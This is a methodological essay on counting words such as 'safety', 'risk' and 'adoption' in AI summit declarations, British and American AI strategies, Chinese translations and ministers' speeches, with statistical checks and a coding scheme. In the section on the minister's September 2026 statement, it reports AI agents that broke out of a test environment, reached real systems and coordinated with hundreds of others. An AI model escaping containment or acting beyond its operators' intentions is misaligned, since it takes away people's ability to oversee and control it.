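Counts of "growth" and "innovation" give little support to the other half of the popular claim, that governments began talking about growth. "Growth" never occurs more than twice, and the count for "innovation" barely changes. The change is in "adoption", which occurs six times in the New Delhi declaration, five of them about spreading the use of AI. The word is absent from Bletchley and the Paris statement, and Seoul's single use refers to the United Nations adopting a resolution. A growth dictionary drawn up from the 2023 text alone would have omitted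 this word. The Paris Call brought back "risk" but kept some of New Delhi's vocabulary, using "adoption" four times, once in the phrase "safe adoption".

Two of the table's five hits for "security" are false matches. Bletchley's only hit is "food security", in a list of public services that AI might improve, and one of the Paris Call's two hits is in the name of the United Nations Security Council. Without these, the first three texts have no hits, New Delhi has two and the Paris Call has one.

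The two real uses of security language in the New Delhi declaration look like substitutions. The Seoul declaration calls for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the Paris statement includes the same three adjectives in a longer list. New Delhi has "secure, trustworthy and robust", which drops "safe". The other use is in a sentence that seems to be based on one from Bletchley. In 2023 governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of AI's potential risks was "especially urgent", and in 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The newer wording replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and drops the urgency, though the drafters may not have worked from the older text. Counting "security" along with "safety" and "safe" therefore raises New Delhi's rate only a little, to 2.2, compared with 14.1 at Bletchley.

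"Fail-safe" refers to mechanisms that developers promise to build so that they can shut down their models, one of the strongest safety commitments in any of the five texts. It is a hit for "safe" only because of the hyphen, and a strict coder would discard it because the sentence does not describe any AI system as safe. Doing so would remove that commitment from the count.

### Seoul with and without its annex

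The UK government's page has only the Seoul declaration. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), also includes the annex, a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science that the leaders welcomed in the declaration. The annex has about 431 words and contains "safety" 14 times. Together, the two texts contain "safety" 22 times in about 1,113 words, or 19.8 times per 1,000 words, nearly double Bletchley's rate.

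Both copies of the Seoul declaration are official, and when safety language peaked depends on which one is counted. Without the annex, the rates of safety language for Bletchley and Seoul are about the same, and the fall starts after Seoul. With the annex, the rate rose sharply in the six months between Bletchley and Seoul, which conflicts with dating the decline from 2023.

The wording of the main Seoul declaration still gives some support to Bologa's view that the summit moved on from frontier labs to how countries use AI across the economy. Three of its eight uses of "safety" are in names: the AI Safety Summit, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the title of the annex. Three more are in the slogan "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity" or a close variant, which makes safety one of three goals. The other two are in "AI safety institutes" and "safety research". The leaders put technical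 matters, such as shared testing methods and the monitoring of safety incidents, in the annex.

Automated word counts of the Japanese copy can also be too low, because text extracted from it sometimes has "Al", with a lower-case L, in place of "AI". A search for "AI safety" would miss six of the phrase's seven occurrences in the main declaration.

### Two Paris texts with four uses each

The Paris statement of February 2025 and the Paris Call of November 2026 each contain "safety" four times, at rates of 5.0 and 4.6, so the word's frequency changed little.

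In the Paris statement, one of the four uses of "safety" is in the name "AI Safety Summit", where the signatories commend the work done at Bletchley. The second is in "Trust and Safety", a set phrase technology companies use for their content moderation teams. The third is in a list of questions for global reflection, alongside sustainable development, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The fourth is in a sentence crediting the Bletchley and Seoul summits with progress in cooperation on AI safety. None of the four is part of a new commitment. The statement's only use of "risk" concerns information integrity, so a count limited to catastrophic harms would be zero.

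One of the four uses in the Paris Call is also in a name, the Frontier Safety Commitments. Another is in a clause on how open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, benefit research, innovation and "safety purposes". The other two are about safety policy. The signatories commit to strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. They also say that incentives can encourage developers to put safety and security first from the design phase.

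Much of what the Paris Call adds is in sentences that don't contain the word "safety", so a count of that word misses it, as the recall check would have shown. Signatories say evaluators should focus on the risks of loss of control and model misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers commit to being able to shut models down even during training and internal use. Policymakers commit to secure channels for whistleblowers.

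These commitments have loopholes. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which leaves them plenty of room to decide how much evaluation to accept. Strict compliance with national safety standards also means little in a country that has none. Even so, a promise with loopholes is much stronger than a compliment to an earlier summit, and the term rate counts them equally.

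Removing names and set phrases is an easy but partial fix. It leaves 11 uses of "safety" for Bletchley (9.7 per 1,000 words), 5 for Seoul (7.3), 2 for the Paris statement (2.5), none for New Delhi and 3 for the Paris Call (3.4). The plateau between Bletchley and Seoul disappears and the rate declines steadily to New Delhi, which fits Bologa's account better than the raw counts do. The rates for the two Paris texts move slightly apart, but the texts differ much more in content.

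Counts of "voluntary" can also mislead. The word occurs ten times in the New Delhi declaration, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". It occurs once in the Paris statement, about commitments from earlier summits, and never in the other three texts. But none of the five is a treaty, and the Bletchley declaration was no more binding for omitting the word. The repetition in New Delhi shows how anxious the drafters were that nobody mistake the text for an obligation. They also chose cautious verbs. The signatories "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook six times, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging something without endorsing it.

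### Could the differences be chance?

In texts this short, a few words either way change the rates, so differences between them can arise by chance. If the 16 uses of "safety" in Bletchley and the Paris statement had fallen at random across the 1,932 words of the two texts, Bletchley, the longer one, would have received 12 or more of them about 14 per cent of the time. Chance could therefore easily produce the halving of the rate between the two.

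The same calculation gives a very different result for "risk". Bletchley has 18 of the 19 uses in the two texts, and a random scatter would give it at least that many about 6 times in 10,000. The chance that all 13 uses in New Delhi and the Paris Call would fall in the Paris Call is about 1 in 10,000. The result for "safety" is again less clear. A random scatter would produce the drop from four uses in the Paris statement to none in New Delhi about 5 per cent of the time, and the return from none to four about 6 per cent of the time.

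All of these figures make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because words cluster. Ten of Bletchley's 18 uses of "risk" are in two consecutive paragraphs. Counting the paragraphs that contain a word, instead of its total uses, is a rough way to allow for this. "Risk" occurs in 7 of Bletchley's 12 paragraphs and bullet points and in 1 of the Paris statement's 16. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000, so the fall in "risk" holds under this stricter test. Running many comparisons can also produce false positives. Comparing six words across all ten pairs of the five texts gives sixty possible tests, of which about three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if nothing had changed.

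The five declarations are the whole population, not a sample, so no test is needed to compare the texts themselves. If "safety" occurs four times in one and never in the next, that difference has no margin of error. But commentators want to learn about the governments behind the texts, and drafters with the same instructions could easily have written "trustworthy AI" where they wrote "safe AI". The test checks whether such chance variation in wording could explain a difference, and for "risk" it could not.

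Host, guest list and genre all changed from one text to the next, so the test can't show whether a difference in word counts reflects a change of mind. For that question there are five observations, one per meeting, however long the texts are.

It is also debatable whether these five texts are the right set to count. The Paris Call came from a meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, as Stanciuc reported, not from the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley. The next summit in that series is due in Geneva in 2027. A count limited to those summits would therefore stop at New Delhi, with "safety" and "risk" both at zero. If the Paris Call is included, there is a fair case for also including the call for control of frontier models that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. Analysts should choose the texts before counting, because the last one determines whether the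 counts end in a collapse or a recovery.

### Who signed

The number of signatories ranged from 11 in Seoul to 92 in New Delhi.

| Declaration | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | no | no | yes |
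| New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris Call | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil-society groups | no | unconfirmed | no |

These lists can change after the event. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration in October 2024. Bologa counted 91 endorsers in New Delhi, but the Indian ministry's list now has 92.

When governments negotiate a text by consensus, any one of them can object to a phrase, so larger groups tend to settle on wording that nobody minds. Bologa argues that the New Delhi declaration's breadth was "by design", because governments could all endorse playbooks and guiding principles that created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The United States and Britain signed it after refusing to sign the Paris statement, and China and Russia signed it too.

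A broad coalition can still agree on strong language about safety. The 28 countries at Bletchley included the United States and China, and they agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The subject of the meeting also matters, and Britain had called the Bletchley summit specifically to discuss safety.

France and Canada are the only governments on the confirmed lists that endorsed all five texts, in which "risk" appeared 18 times, then 4, 1, 0 and 13 over three years. Five of the six governments behind the Paris Call, all but Bahrain, had endorsed the New Delhi text nine months earlier. These five may have changed their minds between February and November, after a summer of AI incidents, but they were also negotiating with a different group of governments. The two texts alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

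There is some evidence that it mattered which countries were involved. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico Europe, France first tried to get the G7 to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings on it, in September and October. The United States would not join a statement with the other six members and asked to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official called the French proposal vaguely defined and expressed concern about bureaucracy. France could publish only a summary in its own name as G7 president. The Paris Call followed three weeks later, and France and Canada are the only G7 members on its confirmed list.

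The strong wording of November 2026 came partly from leaving out, or failing to win over, governments that would have weakened it. The Paris Call is good evidence of what those six governments were willing to endorse, but much weaker evidence that governments in general have returned to emphasizing safety. Plotting it as the next point after New Delhi on a single line would be misleading.

The wording also changed because companies signed the Paris Call, whereas only governments and international organisations had signed the four earlier declarations. At Bletchley, governments could only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities. In the Paris Call, developers make commitments themselves, so the text can include a promise about shutdown mechanisms. Part of the difference between the texts therefore comes from their being different kinds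 of document.

### Two copies of the Paris Call

Official copies of the Paris Call list different signatories. The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society groups. One of these groups is called AI Safety Connect, so a word count that included the signatories would find an extra "safety" in the Canadian copy.

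In the Dutch copy, the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits "verification". The copy from the Élysée, the host, includes the word, so it probably belongs there. The omission matters because verification in international agreements means checking that the parties are doing what they promised. Safety dictionaries are unlikely to include the word, and the counts for the Canadian and Dutch versions of the sentence are the same.

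The evidence favours the Canadian list of signatories. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reported that Japan had not signed the document, and that Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, had said Japan should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي* gave the same explanation. The Dutch error most likely came from a list of attendees. ABC Color, citing the French presidency, reported that the visiting heads of state and government at the meeting were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Adding France gives the same nine countries as the Dutch page.

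Britain has therefore not been confirmed as a signatory, and it probably did not sign on the day. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the prime minister joined the call, spoke of AI's promise for cancer and dementia treatment and the need to be clear-eyed about its risks, and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. It does not mention signing. Stanciuc, writing on the evening after the meeting, also listed six countries. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, so Britain could still join.

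Britain refused to sign in Paris in February 2025 and signed in Paris in November 2026, but neither decision is strong evidence that it rediscovered safety in between. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that in 2025 Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. If the real reason was its complaint that the statement neglected national security, Britain refused the text partly because it contained too little about one kind of harm.

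Britain is also missing from the 2026 list, but its government still spoke about safety. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported in September that Britain had not signed the Finnish-led call. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who wanted it to sign, thought this was partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models and ministers wanted to stay in step with Washington. On 30 November, three weeks after the Paris meeting, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported Andy Burnham telling a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, similarly warned the Paris meeting about loss of control on the same day that her government did not sign the document.

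## What do word counts show in national AI strategies?

A national strategy comes from a single government, so a change in its wording should be better evidence of a change in priorities than a difference between two summit declarations. Britain is a good test because its ministers published six relevant documents in five years. Conservative ministers published the *National AI Strategy* (2021) and a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Labour ministers published Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan and their response to it in January 2025, followed by a progress report, *One Year On*, on 29 January 2026. In September 2026, the AI minister told Parliament about AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

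The table uses the same counting rules for the four Labour documents as for the summit declarations. The document lengths are rounded, which could shift the rates by a few per cent.

| Document | Words | "safety" | "safe" | "risk" | "security" | "growth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford's plan, Jan 2025 | 8,000 | 14 (1.8) | 5 (0.6) | 9 (1.1) | 10 (1.3) | 18 (2.3) |
| Government response, Jan 2025 | 5,000 | 8 (1.6) | 3 (0.6) | 4 (0.8) | 7 (1.4) | 19 (3.8) |
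| One Year On, Jan 2026 | 4,100 | 4 (1.0) | 8 (2.0) | 3 (0.7) | 4 (1.0) | 24 (5.9) |
| AI update, Sept 2026 | 1,200 | 1 (0.8) | 0 | 8 (6.7) | 19 (15.8) | 1 (0.8) |

Between the plan and the progress report, the rate for "safety" falls by more than 40% and the rate for "growth" more than doubles, which at first sight supports the popular claim.

Much of the change comes from the renaming of the AI Safety Institute, which had become the AI Security Institute by January 2026. Clifford's plan and the progress report each name the institute three times. If it had kept its old name, "safety" would have occurred seven times in the progress report, a rate of 1.7, almost the same as the plan's. If the institute's name is left out of both documents, the rate falls from 1.4 to 1.0. That fall could be due to chance, because if the remaining 15 uses were spread at random across the two texts, the plan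 would get at least the 11 it has almost 40% of the time.

Names also inflate the count for "growth". Thirteen of the 24 uses in the progress report are in the names of AI Growth Zones, which are sites where data centres can get planning approval and power more easily, or the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for testing products that current rules hinder. Without such names, the rate rises from 1.9 to 2.7, a much smaller increase than when they are included.

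Counting "safe" along with "safety" reverses the result, since the combined rate rises from 2.4 to 2.9. But some uses of "safe" do not concern harm from AI. One refers to "safe spaces" where firms can try out products, and another to keeping data safe.

Most hits for "risk" and "security" in the plan are false positives. Only one or two of the nine uses of "risk" refer to harm from AI. The others include Britain's risk of falling behind, a regulator's "higher risk tolerance" and the government's need to absorb some risk. "Security" mostly means economic or national security, and none of its ten uses refers to harm from an AI system.

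### A growth plan is not a safety declaration

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in his foreword to the AI opportunities plan that he had commissioned Clifford to devise it. The UK government labelled the plan an independent report, and Clifford wrote parts of it in the first person ("My judgement is..."). The word "safety" appears once in Kyle's foreword and 13 times in Clifford's text. Kyle chose the subject and presented the plan to Parliament, so the government is responsible for the emphasis. But Clifford chose the words, and his job was to find ways for Britain to profit from AI.

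"Safety" occurs 10.6 times per 1,000 words in the Bletchley Declaration and 1.8 times in the plan. Because the two documents had opposite purposes, most of that difference would exist even if ministers' views had not changed.

Comparing sections is fairer. Clifford's plan has a section on "regulation, safety and assurance", where assurance means checking that AI systems work as their makers claim. That section uses "safety" eight times in about 800 words, a rate of 10 per 1,000, which is close to the Bletchley rate.

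The progress report has a section with the same title, so the two can be compared directly:

| The section on regulation, safety and assurance | Plan, Jan 2025 | One Year On, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the section | 800 | 485 |
| Share of the whole document | 10% | 12% |
| "safety" | 8 (10.0) | 3 (6.2) |
| "safety", with the institute's old name restored | 8 (10.0) | 5 (10.3) |
| Words on the institute and on assurance | 170 | 225 |
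| Share of the whole document | 2% | 5% |

The section kept its share of the document, and its part on testing and assurance grew. The UK government reported that the institute had tested 30 frontier models and had more than 100 researchers. This comparison is also flawed, because a progress report naturally focuses on what officials have achieved, and some of the assurance passage is about building a market for assurance services, which is partly growth policy.

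Two forewords by Keir Starmer, then prime minister, allow another fair comparison because they are the same kind of text by the same author. He wrote one for the response of January 2025 and the other for the progress report a year later. They are about 475 and 480 words long, and each uses "safety" once. The first lists AI safety among Britain's existing strengths, and the second promises to support growth while "upholding the highest standards of safety", which is if anything a firmer commitment. He used "growth" once in the first and five times in the second, including twice in the name of the Growth Zones.

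Word counts can mislead even when the documents are of the same type, because one may quote another. The government set out its response to Clifford's plan as a table, with each of his recommendations beside its answer. Five of the response's eight uses of "safety", including one in a section heading, are copied from the plan, so adding the two documents' counts together would count those five twice.

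Ministers also reuse their own sentences. In the progress report, Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, wrote that Britain would succeed only if people had "the confidence this technology is safe" and support through the changes AI brings. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), published in June, has nearly the same sentence. Counting both as signs that safety was returning to British policy would mean counting one stock sentence twice.

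In all these documents, safety is a means to something else. Clifford wrote that regulation, safety and assurance could drive innovation and growth. Officials began the matching section of the progress report by calling safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". This framing barely changed in a year. A government that values safety because it helps adoption could lose interest in it once people adopt AI anyway.

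### Counting commitments

Counting recommendations avoids some of these problems, because repeating a word does not create another recommendation. Two of Clifford's 50 are mainly about safety. Recommendation 23 was to support and expand the AI Safety Institute, and recommendation 29 was to develop assurance tools and fund safety research. A looser count would add recommendation 26, on steering regulators towards "safe AI innovation", and recommendation 20, on headhunting elite researchers, some of whom might work at the institute. Safety recommendations therefore make up 4 to 8 per cent of the 50. A search for "safety" would find 20, 23 and 29 but miss 26.

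The 2021 strategy gives an earlier baseline, since it begins with a list of 39 planned actions. Three of them, about 8 per cent, concern safety. Officials would monitor developments to improve the government's awareness of AI safety, update guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, and work with defence and national security experts to "mitigate catastrophic risks". The third was arguably the most important, but it does not contain the word "safety".

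Britain's 2021 AI strategy was already a growth strategy. Ministers called it a plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", a phrase that Starmer nearly repeated in 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the strategy's regulatory concerns were mainly bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs, and that it left more extreme dangers to a section near the end. An analyst who starts in 2021, before ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit, would find little or no fall by 2025 in the share of commitments about safety.

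The kind of harm discussed did change, with stronger wording on catastrophic harms in the 2021 strategy than in the 2025 plan. In 2021 the UK government wrote that it took seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and that it wanted to steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction". Clifford's 2025 plan mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor catastrophic risk, even though he predicted rapid progress and the arrival of AI agents.

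The UK government made its most important safety promise of January 2025 in its answer to recommendation 23. It said it would consult on legislation to protect the public from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and that it intended to make the institute a statutory body. The answer does not contain the word "safety", so the promise added nothing to the count. A year later, officials reported that they had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions and mentioned neither the legislation nor the statutory status. This omission is better evidence of demotion than anything in the table, but readers would notice it only by comparing the two documents.

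### The 2023 white paper

The white paper is hard to place in this series because its subject was regulation. The technology secretary's *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (Donelan, 2023), which presented it, listed five principles for regulators, the first of which was "safety, security and robustness". Each time a document lists the principles, its counts for "safety" and "security" each rise by one, whether or not the surrounding passage is about either.

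Ministers presented the white paper on 29 March 2023, and the UK government corrected the consultation questions in the online text on 3 August. The correction probably doesn't affect a count of the word "safety".

The white paper's title describes its approach only as "pro-innovation", but after the Bletchley summit, the ministerial foreword to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response* described the approach as "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". An analyst who relied on the foreword would attribute language from after the summit to a text from before it.

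That document and the January 2025 response are both "government responses", but the first answers a public consultation on regulation and the second answers a growth plan. Matching them by type alone would repeat the mistake of comparing documents of different genres.

### A statement about loss of control

Narayan's statement of September 2026 is the hardest case for a word count. He described agents that had broken out of a test environment, reached real systems and, in one case, coordinated with hundreds of other agents over several days. He warned that if capabilities outran the techniques for controlling them, they could pose a significant risk to "public safety and national security". The statement doesn't use the word "safety" anywhere else, so a word count would rank it as the least concerned with safety of the four texts, which is clearly wrong.

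The vocabulary had changed. "Control" and "controls" occur six times in the statement, always about controlling AI. In Clifford's plan, which is nearly seven times as long, they occur twice, once about copyright and once about bureaucracy. "Incident" occurs ten times in the statement. Adding the exact phrase "loss of control" to a dictionary would produce no matches in the statement, since Narayan did not use it.

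"Security" accounted for most of the count, with 19 uses. Nine are in names or titles, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Most of the others are about protecting computer systems, but one refers to strengthening the "security and alignment" of models before release, which a minister would probably have called safety in 2023.

Two weeks later Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people". The letter has about 190 words, so this single use of "safety" gives a rate of 5.3 per 1,000 words, more than six times the statement's rate, although the letter contains much less about the dangers of AI. By 1 December the Prime Minister's Office was promising an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, so ministers had evidently not given up the term.

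### The American documents

In the United States, the change came abruptly with a new president. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title and filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It required companies training the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and three days later he signed a two-page replacement on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The word "safe" appears in the replacement only where it cites the title of Biden's order.

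Even without a term rate, readers can see that the administration had dropped safety from its stated policy. The replacement order made "global AI dominance" the goal and required officials to write an action plan to achieve it.

The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a closer match for Clifford's plan, because both are growth plans with sections on testing. None of the Action Plan's section headings contains "safety". One is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability means working out why a model produces a given output. The White House wrote that even experts often cannot explain a model's behaviour, which makes models hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In other sections, it recommended developing the science of evaluating AI systems and testing frontier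 models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The section on biosecurity recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Biden's order had also used federal funding to promote DNA screening, so the measure appears both in a document known for its focus on safety and in one that supposedly abandoned it. Detecting all of this would require a dictionary that includes terms such as "interpretability", "evaluation" and "biosecurity", because a count of "safety" alone would miss it.

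But the broader dictionary would also hide the loss of a legal duty. Biden had required developers to report their test results. After the change of president, the action plan kept the research topics but relied on partnership with developers instead.

### Translating "safety"

Comparisons between countries add the problem of language. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. They looked at which words occur near one another by moving a window of 15 words or phrases along each text and scoring every pair:

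$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of windows that contain $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. The score is 0 if the words occur together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they only ever occur together.

"Safety" was closest to "health" in the EU texts (0.52), to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34) in the American ones, and to "stability" (0.24) in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the word to mean safe products in Europe, well-engineered systems in America and social order in China. In the American texts, "risk" was more central to the network than "safety", so counting only "safety" would understate American concern with harm.

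The European result is the best supported, since "health" occurs in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". The American result is weak because "robustness" occurs in only 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, a single use of a word falls into 15 windows, so the finding probably rests on one sentence that lists "safety" and "robustness" together. "Reliability" also occurs in 15 windows. The published scores fit only about 2,000 windows for the American texts, far fewer than the full text of Biden's order would produce, so Guo and Zhang must have used short extracts or discarded most of the words.

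Word counts for Chinese strategies in English also depend on the translator. The word 安全 (*anquan*), the most connected word in the Chinese network, means both safety and security, so a translator has to choose one English word each time. Suppose a strategy uses 安全 30 times and its English translation is 3,000 words long. If one translator writes "safety" for 20 of those uses and another for 10, the same document has "safety" rates of 6.7 and 3.3 per 1,000 words.

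Some compounds have a clear translation, so an analyst can count them separately. 国家安全 is always "national security" and 网络安全 is nearly always "cybersecurity". But 人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". The British institute's old and new names can both be translated as 人工智能安全研究所, so a Chinese reader might never learn that the name had changed.

For China, it is sensible to count 安全 in the original texts and compare it with the combined count of "safety" and "security" in English texts. The levels are still not comparable, because 安全 has a broader meaning that includes political stability. Comparing changes over time within one country's documents is safer, but Guo and Zhang's study cannot show these changes because it pools each jurisdiction's texts from 2023 to 2025 into a single network. For the United States, that could put Biden's order and the policy that replaced it into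 the same average.

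## What can ministers' speeches show?

Ministers make speeches every few weeks, whereas governments publish national strategies every few years. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary until July 2026, gave at least three speeches about AI between 28 January and 8 June of that year. Each speech has a date, an audience and one person responsible for its wording. An analyst can therefore tell roughly when the language changed and whose it was, which is impossible with a declaration that ninety governments signed.

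The audience may shape a speech as much as the speaker's priorities do. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) told an audience at the financial news company that Britain was in a race for the future and didn't burden business with needless red tape. At RUSI in April, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) spoke of a ruptured world order and of building resilience to AI's risks. In June, in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, Kendall (2026) told companies that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. Someone who found only the first two speeches would think she was turning her attention to risk, while the last two alone would suggest a return to growth. The differences are probably due to her audiences rather than a change in her priorities.

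Speechwriters also reuse lines. In all three speeches Kendall called AI the engine of economic power and hard power, and in two of them she mentioned that she had studied history at university. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, twice promised to give people "the peace of mind" that he would keep them safe. He repeated the promise a week later in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Repeated lines like these are not independent evidence of a minister's concern.

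### Building a series

Speech pages on GOV.UK, the British government's website, usually give the speaker, the dates of delivery and publication, and a label for the kind of text. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's speech of 12 October, is labelled as a transcript "exactly as it was delivered". Other speeches on the site are labelled as drafts or speaker's notes, which may differ from what the minister said.

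Even the exact transcript has a gap, marked "POLITICAL" in brackets, because officials cut party-political passages before they publish. Two of Kendall's speeches have similar gaps with different markers, so a search for one marker misses the others. In her June speech, the gap comes just before she says that the government "takes a different approach", so officials probably cut an attack on the Conservatives. A study of how the two parties differ will therefore miss some of the passages in which ministers compare them.

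Searching by the speaker's name is safer than filtering by department or topic. A department filter would break the series in July 2026, because Andy Burnham, who became prime minister on 20 July, removed Kendall and dissolved her department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The Cabinet Office published Narayan's October speech. A topic filter also fails, because GOV.UK files that speech under artificial intelligence but files Starmer (2026), *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, under science and innovation.

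Page headings can distort word counts, as the running headers of a declaration can. Narayan was "Minister for AI and Online Safety" in February 2026 and "Minister for Artificial Intelligence" by October, so the count of "safety" on his pages would fall by one because his job title changed. Other sites republish the speeches, sometimes with errors. One copy of his February speech contains the same sentence twice.

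Many remarks never become published speeches. After Narayan appeared at a trade event on 11 June, the organisers issued a press release, *UK Minister of AI Kanishka Narayan Outlines Bold Vision* (The AI Summit London, 2026). When Burnham gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in November, the Prime Minister's Office published a news story that mixed paraphrase and quotation. The committee's transcript would be a better source for a count.

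Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, covers what ministers say in both chambers and their written answers to members' questions. Its editors tidy up slips and repetitions but leave in the political attacks. Members choose what to ask, so the number of answers about AI safety reflects Parliament's interest more than the government's. The headings can also mislead. A December 2025 question about AI systems that evade human control appears under "Safety", while a February 2026 question about how the government defined "loss of control" appears under "National Security".

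In the United States, the White House posts officials' remarks, and Roll Call, a news outlet that covers Congress, hosts transcripts with word counts and running times. France's public information site, Vie publique, has a searchable collection of political speeches.

Analysts should match occasions before comparing words. Sunak's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) and Starmer's speech three years later make a good pair, because both men were prime minister and spoke at the same annual event in June. The AI summit speeches by Sunak at Bletchley, Vice President J. D. Vance in Paris and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, in New Delhi can also be compared. They are not a perfect match, because Sunak was the host and had chosen safety as the subject.

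### Counting two speeches

Sunak gave his fullest account of AI risk at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before Bletchley. The table compares that speech with *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), using the same counting rules as for the declarations. Each cell gives the number of hits, then the rate per 1,000 words. Speech lengths are rounded.

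| Speech | Words | "safety" | "safe" | "risk" | "opportunity" | "adoption" | "control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, Oct 2023 | 2,170 | 9 (4.1) | 9 (4.1) | 16 (7.4) | 6 (2.8) | 0 | 1 (0.5) |
| Kratsios, Feb 2026 | 1,790 | 4 (2.2) | 0 | 3 (1.7) | 4 (2.2) | 14 (7.8) | 4 (2.2) |

Kratsios told his audience that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". But Sunak, in a speech about danger, used "opportunity" at a slightly higher rate than Kratsios did. The new word in Kratsios's speech is "adoption", as it was in the New Delhi declaration.

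Adding "control" to the dictionary would make the results for these speeches more misleading, although Narayan's statement of September 2026 relied on the word, which is a reason to include it. Sunak used it once, about humanity losing control of AI. Kratsios used it four times, twice about oppressive or centralised government and twice about countries keeping hold of their own data and policies. With the larger dictionary, Kratsios would appear more worried than Sunak about losing control of AI.

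Kratsios used the word "safety" four times in his speech at the New Delhi summit, but the declaration his government endorsed there never uses it. Counting the word would therefore make his speech seem more supportive of safety than the declaration, although he used the word mainly to object to it.

### Four ways to mention safety

Researchers should code each use of the word "safety" by the position the speaker takes on it. They should code the sentence together with its neighbours, because speakers often name a subject in one sentence and judge it in the next.

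| Code | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | The speaker treats preventing harm from AI as something to do or support | Sunak wants AI systems to be safe before their release |
| Qualifying | The speaker accepts the concern but limits it or ranks it below something else | Vance allows that some safety concerns remain |
| Rejecting | The speaker argues against attention to safety, or sets it aside for another subject | Kratsios says a focus on safety entrenches incumbents |
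| Naming | The word is in a name or a report of someone else's view, and the speaker takes no position | Kratsios reports what Vance did in Paris |

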